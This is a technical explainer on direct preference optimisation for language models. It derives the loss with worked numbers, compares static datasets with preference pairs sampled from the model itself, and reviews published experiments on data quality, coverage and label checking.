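# Preference data for direct preference optimisation: converting static datasets or sampling from the model

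## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and four ways to obtain the pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on human comparisons. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of text that the language model generates throughout training. DPO trains the language model directly on stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or any generation during training, and its loss is much like a binary classifier's.

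Anyone with a model and a downloaded preference dataset can start DPO immediately, but other models or people usually wrote the responses in the dataset, and the model being trained might never produce anything like them. Developers can train on the data anyway, convert the data to be closer to the model's own output, or have the model write new responses and get those labelled.

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). For example, if the prompt asks why the sky is blue, one response might explain that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, while the other says the sky reflects the sea. An annotator marks the first as chosen. The label records only which response was preferred, not how much better it is or whether it is any good.

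DPO uses two copies of the language model. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the copy whose weights $\theta$ change in training. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, normally of the policy as it was at the start. A language model assigns every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word pieces). DPO compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same response, so it measures how much training has raised or lowered that probability, regardless of how likely the response was at the start.

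### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset that supplies the prompts, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ is to prompt $x$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to produce only a few high-scoring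 answers.

Nobody observes the reward itself, only comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, links the two:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

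The loss follows in four steps.

1. Solve the objective for an arbitrary reward. The best policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as minimising the divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that the policy cannot affect. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two are the same.
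2. Turn the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute.
3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel.
4. Write $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

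What now stands in for the reward is the implicit reward, which needs only the two models' probabilities for a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs in the dataset. The policy and its frozen copy thus double as a reward model. Dropping $Z(x)$ loses nothing: Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the policy it favours.

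### One pair in numbers

This example uses $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper, and a pair partway through training. The log-probabilities below are invented but plausible for short responses.

| Response | $\log\pi_\theta$ | $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42.0 | −45.0 | +3.0 | +0.30 |
| Rejected | −38.0 | −36.0 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

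Training has made the chosen response about 20 times as likely as it was ($e^3$) and the rejected one about a seventh as likely ($e^{-2}$). The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. The policy therefore gives the recorded label a probability of $\sigma(0.50)=0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62=0.47$. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

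The gradient shows what the next update will do with the pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(-0.50)=0.38$ here, is the weight of the pair. It was 0.50 at the start, it would be 0.62 if the margin were −0.50, and it falls to 0.12 once the margin reaches 2. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore affect the update more than pairs it already orders correctly. This weighting is essential. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen summaries and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model degenerated into repeating the word "when".

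A larger $\beta$ makes a pair's weight fall sooner as the policy shifts towards the preferred response. With $\beta=0.5$, the same log-probabilities give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08, so the policy stays nearer its reference.

In the table, the rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one under the policy (−38 against −42), although the pair already counts as correctly ordered under the loss. This is common in real runs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

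### Where the two responses come from

The DPO loss is calculated the same way whoever wrote the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count that as an advantage of DPO, since it can learn from another model's text. The source still matters, if only because the loss cannot directly promote a good response that never appears in the data, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

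A static dataset contains responses that other models or people wrote before training and that stay fixed during it. The standard example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 63,967 prompts. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The 255,864 responses yield about 340,000 pairs. Labelling by people is the older method. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, in which an unidentified language model wrote both responses and people picked one.

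One-off sampling builds the pairs from the starting model's own responses instead of text from other sources. Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the ranking model PairRM, and kept the best and the worst. The pairs then stayed fixed. The original outline of DPO also starts with responses sampled from the reference model, and introduces public datasets as the option people would rather use in practice. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings and made all six possible pairs from each set of four.

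A policy changes during training, so even responses sampled from it earlier go out of date. Semi-online DPO therefore copies the current weights into the generating model every $s$ training steps. Lanchantin and colleagues tried $s$ = 5, 10 and 100; at $s=10$, a run of 1,500 steps updates the generator about 150 times. One-off sampling corresponds to $s=\infty$.

Online DPO is at the other end, with $s=1$. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, sampled two responses from the current policy at every step, had a language model choose between them, and updated the policy immediately. They applied the usual DPO gradient, treating each pair as fixed data even though the sampled text depends on the weights. All four methods use the same loss and differ only in how they obtain the pairs.

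### Who supplies the label

Newly sampled responses have no labels, unlike those in a static dataset. Human annotation at every step would be prohibitively expensive, so an automatic labeller has to label them.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry formula above, with its own scores in place of the implicit rewards. For open-ended chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues scored samples with the reward model Athene-RM-8B and paired the highest-scoring sample with the lowest. Guo and colleagues note that reward models also have a distribution problem, because they are trained on one collection of responses but must score text from a policy that keeps changing.

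A language-model judge is a general model prompted to say which of two responses is better. It needs no special training, and rewording the prompt changes the criterion. When Guo and colleagues prompted their judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its quality stayed above the starting model's. Judges can favour whichever response comes first, so the same group ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The evidence that judges agree with people is decent but narrow. In the summarisation study by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67 to 70% of comparisons involving DPO summaries, depending on the prompt, while the raters agreed with one another on 65%. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 also favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

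A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known correct one, which limits it to tasks such as mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues used Math-Verify, which treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. They drew the chosen response at random from the correct samples and the rejected one from the incorrect samples, and skipped any prompt whose samples were all correct or all incorrect. This excluded roughly half the maths prompts in each batch of their combined training runs. Such a verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes as a good response. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions for much the same reason.

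### Two meanings of "offline"

Papers use "offline" for both static datasets and one-off sampling, which makes their headline comparisons easy to misread. Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch between the data and the policy. The initial shift is the difference between the source of the data and the policy at the start of training. The gradual shift is the policy's movement away from that starting point as it trains. Static datasets involve both shifts, while responses sampled once from the starting model involve only the gradual shift.

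Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use "offline" for fixed public datasets. Their experiments use IPO, which is closely related to DPO but has a squared loss. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, use "offline" for a single round of sampling and labelling from the starting model. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), a theoretical paper, also uses "offline" for a fixed log that comes from the starting policy.

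| Work | Source of the "offline" pairs | What the gap to online training reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Static datasets with human labels | Both shifts, plus a change of labeller from people to a language model |
| Tang and colleagues | Static public datasets | Both shifts; the online labels come from a model trained on the same static pairs |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Starting model, sampled once | The gradual shift |
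| Xu and colleagues | Starting model, sampled once | The gradual shift, with the number of labelled pairs held equal |

Meng and colleagues use both meanings of "offline" in one paper. Their "Base" experiments use UltraFeedback unchanged, while their "Instruct" experiments use regenerated responses. They describe the regenerated responses as closer to on-policy (written by the policy itself), but call DPO an offline method in both settings. The two sets of experiments also start from different models, so the difference between their scores does not isolate the effect of the responses.

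A large gap in a comparison like Guo's or Tang's gives someone with a static dataset reason to doubt its responses, but it does not show that sampling has to continue throughout training. A gap in a comparison like Lanchantin's or Xu's is evidence about refreshing and gives no direct information about how static data would have performed.

### The recurring tests

Most chat experiments report results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge, normally GPT-4 Turbo, compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Longer answers tend to win, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, and the score averages those preferences after controlling for length. The adjustment raised the benchmark's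 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. The same online DPO model from Lanchantin and colleagues had a length-controlled win rate of 83.1% with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 60.1% with GPT-4o. The percentages are therefore much safer to compare within a paper than across papers.

Arena-Hard works similarly, but its 500 prompts are harder and mostly technical, and it compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. GSM8K doesn't require a judge because each of its roughly 8,500 grade-school word problems has a numerical answer that a verifier can check.

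## How the source of the responses affects what DPO learns

All four ways of obtaining pairs use the same loss, so differences between the trained policies have to come from the responses in the pairs. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that the loss favours for a given collection of pairs. For one prompt, let $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)$ be its share of the rejected ones. A policy flexible enough to minimise the loss exactly would be

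$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This follows if we assume, as Pan and colleagues do, that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from their two distributions. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $a$ then beats $b$ in the data with frequency $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{rejected}}(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with frequency $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{rejected}}(a)$. The loss is lowest when the policy's predicted odds match the ratio of these frequencies. The predicted log-odds are the difference between the two implicit rewards, and writing those out gives the formula. This doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Independence is a strong assumption for real datasets, though, because the label depends on both responses.

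With three possible responses and $\beta=1$, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ | $\pi_{\text{rejected}}$ | Chosen ÷ rejected | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ × ratio | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.89. A was the model's most likely response, but it loses more than half its probability because it is rejected far more often than chosen. At the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power. B's probability is then 90%, C's is 10% and A's is about one in a million.

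The ratio reflects any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, whether or not it relates to quality. If a strong model wrote most of the chosen responses in a static dataset and weak models wrote most of the rejected ones, DPO raises the probability of the strong model's characteristic phrases along with its better answers.

Pan and colleagues also infer that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can get. With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the best policy is exactly the chosen distribution. The limit is looser at small $\beta$. If the reference model and the rejected responses split evenly between a good answer and a bad one, and 60% of the chosen responses are good, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives the good answer 98% of the time. The policy still can't learn from the data about an answer that never appears there.

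### Responses missing from the data

Now remove A from the pairs and leave the relative frequencies of B and C alone. A's ratio becomes 0/0, and the loss is at its minimum whenever B is 3.33 times as likely as C. That is true of the policy in the table. It is equally true of a policy that never produces A and of one that produces it 90% of the time:

| Policy | A | B | C | B ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
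| Best policy with full data | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Never A | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3.33 |
| Mostly A | 0.90 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 3.33 |

All three have the same DPO loss on the reduced data, although the starting model gives response A most often, because the loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset. RLHF would distinguish between the three because it samples from the policy and penalises divergence from the reference model on those samples.

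Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data source gives reasonable probability to every response that any candidate policy might produce. RLHF needs this coverage only for policies near the reference model. Without full coverage, a DPO-trained policy can end up with infinite KL divergence from its reference. The researchers' remedy, HyPO, trains with DPO on the static pairs and calculates the KL penalty from unlabelled responses sampled from the policy. It beat plain DPO on summarisation and on AlpacaEval 2.

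The coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues is about a single training step. If a good response never appears in the data, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. A response that appears gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy predicts. At the start, the policy predicts that each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. With the full data above, A wins 20% of its comparisons with the other two responses, B wins 70% and C wins 63%, so training lowers the probability of A and raises the probabilities of B and C.

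The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio without affecting the others, which is not quite true even for a lookup table with one score per response. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. When A is missing, training raises B's score and lowers C's until B is 3.33 times as likely as C. A's score stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.600 to 0.593 because the total has changed.

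In a neural network the effect can be much larger, since every response depends on the same weights. To first order, an update on one pair changes the log-probability of any other response $y$ by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y)\;\approx\;\eta\,\beta\,w\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the weight of the pair. A missing response gains if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the chosen response, and loses if it resembles the rejected one. A close paraphrase of the chosen response will therefore tend to rise with it. What remains of the theorem is that the loss gives missing responses no direct push, so their probabilities depend on how the network generalises, and the data offer no check on the result.

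Song and colleagues show that when a model shares parameters between responses, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and shift it to a better response that isn't in the data. They also show that without this sharing, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses instead.

### Where the probability goes

DPO training sometimes lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the more distinct responses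 in UltraFeedback, whose pairs come from models of different ability. When both responses become less likely, the probability moves to text outside the pairs, which may be good or bad.

The source of the rejected response may matter here partly because of how the softmax works. A language model uses a softmax to turn token scores into probabilities. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so at those positions in the rejected response, the loss pushes the recorded token down without pushing a chosen token up. The table shows one gradient step, with a step size of 1 on the token scores, for an invented distribution after "The sky is".

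| Next token | Before | After lowering "plaid" | After lowering "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| clear | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| grey | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| plaid | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Lowering the probability of "plaid" frees less than one percentage point, yet "blue" gains ten, mostly from "clear" and "grey". Lowering the probability of "blue", which the model was likely to say, instead spreads probability over the alternatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the concentration of probability on already likely outputs the squeezing effect, and finds it stronger when the rejected response is initially unlikely. Rejected responses written by other models are more often unlikely under the policy than the policy's own samples are.

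Two other studies support this. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO update can shift probability to a response that nobody preferred, particularly if that response was already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, chosen and rejected responses both became less likely and probability concentrated on outputs the model was confident in. That model is very small, however, and the Mistral result shows that the effect does not always occur.

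### Do very unlikely chosen responses stop the gradient?

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about static data. The method trains vision-language models on self-generated pairs to reduce hallucination, partly because DPO supposedly cannot learn from a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write. The paper argues that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$ goes to zero, the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ goes to infinity, the weight of the pair goes to zero and the gradient vanishes.

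The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ shrink together, whereas the argument holds $\pi_\theta$ fixed. If a chosen response has a log-probability of −120, while the policy's own responses of the same length average −60, its implicit reward at the start is still $0.1\times(-120+120)=0$. Every pair therefore begins with a weight of 1/2, however improbable its responses are. The rest of the gradient doesn't vanish either, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and this is larger for unlikely tokens.

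The worry is more justified later in training. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight has dropped to 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, which takes a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. Even if that whole difference came from raising the chosen response, its log-probability would rise only to −100, and it would still be $e^{40}$ times less likely than a typical response from the policy. The policy may pick up general traits from such a response, but the pair can lose most of its influence on training long before the policy would write anything close to it.

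Zhang and colleagues also claim that the KL penalty confines the policy to responses the reference model can produce. But a softmax gives every token some probability, so a standard language model gives every finite response some probability too. The KL term is also part of the objective behind DPO, but the DPO loss does not measure it on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues prove that the divergence can be infinite, which is hard to reconcile with any such confinement.

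### Tang et al.'s controlled comparison

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between static data and online sampling, using IPO and Google's T5 models. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, then used it to relabel the pairs and to stand in for human judgement throughout. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they used the same pairs to train a preference model of the policy's size, which then labelled new samples from the policy, so both methods started with the same preference information.

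They measured win rates against a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts, and compared runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally won more at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though they swept training settings only for the offline runs. The difference was clearest for summarisation and helpful dialogue. Supervised training had already covered both responses in every static pair, so the static data were not especially far from what the policy would generate, whereas a downloaded dataset will often be further away.

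Tang and colleagues first hypothesised that online training does better because it covers more responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on the same pairs in random order. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so shuffling changes only when the policy trains on each pair. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original static pairs, although light shuffling did no harm. They conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap.

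The result about ordering had important exceptions. Shuffled data came much closer to online performance on conversations from Chatbot Arena, and also matched it fairly well when the loss simply raised the probability of the winning response. Larger policies narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks. That result is therefore least secure for the larger models that people now train, and coverage may matter more for them than it suggests.

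The second hypothesis was that static responses are not good enough. Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. In theory, the trained policy should have outperformed the policy that generated the data. They suggest that the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response, whereas real data cover a small part of the space. The example with A removed shows how this could happen. A loss that compares only excellent responses does little to constrain the probability of the mediocre ones that the starting policy is still more likely to produce.

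The other three explanations did not account for the gap either:

- **Classification accuracy.** Offline policies learned to order 60–70% of the static pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below about 50% and still wrote better responses.
- **The contrastive loss.** Training only on the winning responses left a gap on two of three datasets.
- **Model size.** The gap between static and online data narrowed as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but slowly.

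Closeness to the starting policy did help. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online checkpoint (step 800) worked better than pairs with one response from that checkpoint and one from the final online policy (step 4,000), even though both sets had a clear contrast in quality. The first set was not consistently better than the original static pairs, which were also close to the starting model because of the supervised training. These results support sampling near the beginning of training, but they don't separate the benefit of closeness from the effects of other differences between the checkpoints.

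### When sampling and rejected responses help

The benefit of on-policy sampling also depends on how often the starting model produces good responses. Tajwar and colleagues varied this using rewards based on response length. In one task, the best response was as short as possible, which the starting model rarely produced. In another, the best response was the average length in the data, which the model produced very often. They trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and varied how many responses they sampled before replacing them with newer ones.

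Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the target length was very short, but made little difference when it was already typical. Skewing the preference data away from the starting model's usual lengths increased the advantage of fresh samples. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, fresher samples also gave higher rewards for two other algorithms. However, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, so stale samples were not always a problem.

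Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses, using static data for both, to isolate the effect of lowering the probability of rejected responses. DPO improved more on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, and it did much better when the target was very short responses. The two methods tied when the target was the average length. DPO with pairs sampled from the current policy did best on the two short-response tasks, so the benefits of sampling and of pushing rejected responses down seem to add up. Sampling finds responses that the policy might produce, and the loss then quickly moves probability between them.

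### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response affected the win rate more than the quality of the rejected one. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. A separate reward model ranked five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. Pairing the worst response with better and better chosen ones raised the win rate after training from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the rejected response only moved the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

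A further experiment separated quality from the preference gap, which is the difference between the chosen and rejected reward scores.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Win rates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses | Large gap, approximately | 24.3% → 33.0% | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses | Small gap, approximately | 21.3% → 28.4% | 7.1 |
| Gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54 | Identical, higher-scoring chosen responses | 31.6% → 33.0% | 1.4 |
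| Gap widened from 1.34 to 4.51 | Identical, lower-scoring chosen responses | 28.4% → 29.2% | 0.8 |

A bigger intervention alone does not explain the gains from quality. The average chosen score rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points in the two quality comparisons, while the gap grew by 1.6 and 3.2 points in the other two. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap constant also means improving the rejected ones, but the runs with a fixed chosen response suggest that this contributes little. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from wider gaps in another comparison, but the chosen responses there also had higher scores, so the runs with a fixed chosen response are the better guide to the gap's effect.

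These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, who got almost nothing from excellent responses, if better chosen responses help when the starting policy is close enough to learn from them. Both responses in each of Tang's excellent pairs came from the same policy, which had moved well away from the starting point, and there was no deliberate difference in quality between them. Pan's pairs always had a better and a worse response. Lack of contrast doesn't fully explain the different results, because Tang's pairs that set the step-800 checkpoint against the final policy also did poorly. The studies also used different model sizes and losses, and neither varied response quality and closeness to the starting policy independently.

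Pan and colleagues found that changing the rejected response had a small effect, while Tajwar and colleagues found that pushing it down had a large one. These results are also compatible, because Pan and colleagues swapped one rejected response for another and still pushed it down, whereas Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with training that did not push responses down. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into its two parts and finds that raising chosen responses steers the model most at first. Pushing down rejected responses has a clear steering effect only later in training, and only in the paper's out-of-distribution tests. A benchmark close to the training data could therefore understate the value of pushing them down.

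Pan and colleagues found that when the chosen responses were fixed and the rejected ones came from the current policy, DPO performed almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Based on Tajwar's length experiments, we would expect this if the chosen responses were already likely under the starting policy. Pan and colleagues sorted their responses by reward score rather than by that likelihood, so their results can't show whether this is the reason.

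## Deciding whether a model needs its own responses

Converting a static dataset or replacing it with new samples may be unnecessary work. Rewriting the responses won't correct wrong labels, and some models improve more on other models' text than on their own. Developers can first check whether the labels are accurate, how likely the policy is to write the dataset's responses, and whether those responses are better than the ones it already writes.

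### Checking the labels

A reward model that wasn't used in the original labelling can check the labels by scoring both responses in every pair. A label is suspect if the rejected response scores higher. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports this check for five open DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. The reward model's scores matched the recorded label on only 70–80% of pairs in the first four. They matched more often on code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse response easy to spot. In HelpSteer, the two responses often had nearly equal scores, so those labels carry little information either way.

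A label may be right even when a reward model disagrees with it, because reward models make mistakes and people often disagree about which response is better. Reading a sample of the disputed pairs is the simplest way to find out which labels to distrust.

Djuhera and colleagues then filtered and merged the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix:

1. A language model rated the prompts. They kept pairs with good or excellent prompts and dropped the very easy ones.
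2. They dropped every pair on which the reward model disagreed with the label.
3. They dropped the pairs whose chosen responses scored in the bottom quarter of their dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
4. They removed duplicates, which left 170,000 pairs.
5. This version did poorly on code and instruction-following, so they added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with weaker prompts.

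The final dataset has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original five. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Across eight models, the final version beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The first version, which used filtering alone, barely beat TuluDPO on Llama and did worse on two of the eight models, so much of the gain came from rebalancing the tasks. The researchers also chose the additions after seeing the benchmark results and then tested on the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. For Llama, choosing TuluDPO over UltraFeedback gained 2.6 points, more than all the later curation. Switching to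 a better static dataset is therefore worth trying before converting a poor one.

### Measuring how likely the responses are

We can measure how far a stored response is from the policy's own writing by comparing its average log-probability per token under the policy with the averages for a few responses sampled from the policy. The stored response can be scored by running it and its prompt through the policy, without generating any text. The average matters because total log-probability falls with length. A 200-token response at −0.6 per token has the same total, −120, as a 100-token response at −1.2.

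A policy will nearly always assign a lower probability to static responses than to its own. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that the policy gave its own response the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model. Judging by the paper's description, these comparisons appear to use total rather than average probability.

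This gap is a poor guide to which data will work better. The figure was 91% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 87% for Phi-2, yet Llama improved more on its own responses and Phi-2 improved more on static ones. For a third model, Zephyr-7B, a round of static training only raised the figure from 89% to 90%, but reversed which data helped it more. Likelihood is more useful for finding individual pairs that are potentially problematic, such as those with a rejected response so improbable that lowering its probability further mostly reinforces the responses the policy already produces.

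### Static and on-policy data in every order

Sun and colleagues tested the four possible orders of static and on-policy data across two rounds of DPO. They used three models with different amounts of earlier training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and Zephyr-7B through supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers fine-tuned the third, a pretrained 2.7-billion-parameter model called Phi-2, on chat data themselves.

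For the static pairs, they took UltraFeedback's highest-scoring response to each prompt and a random one of the other three. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled two responses to each of the same prompts from the policy at the start of the round, so each on-policy round uses one-off sampling. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, so a change of labeller can't explain any difference. Each round began with a new reference model, copied from the current policy, and used a $\beta$ of 0.01.

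The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Data used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

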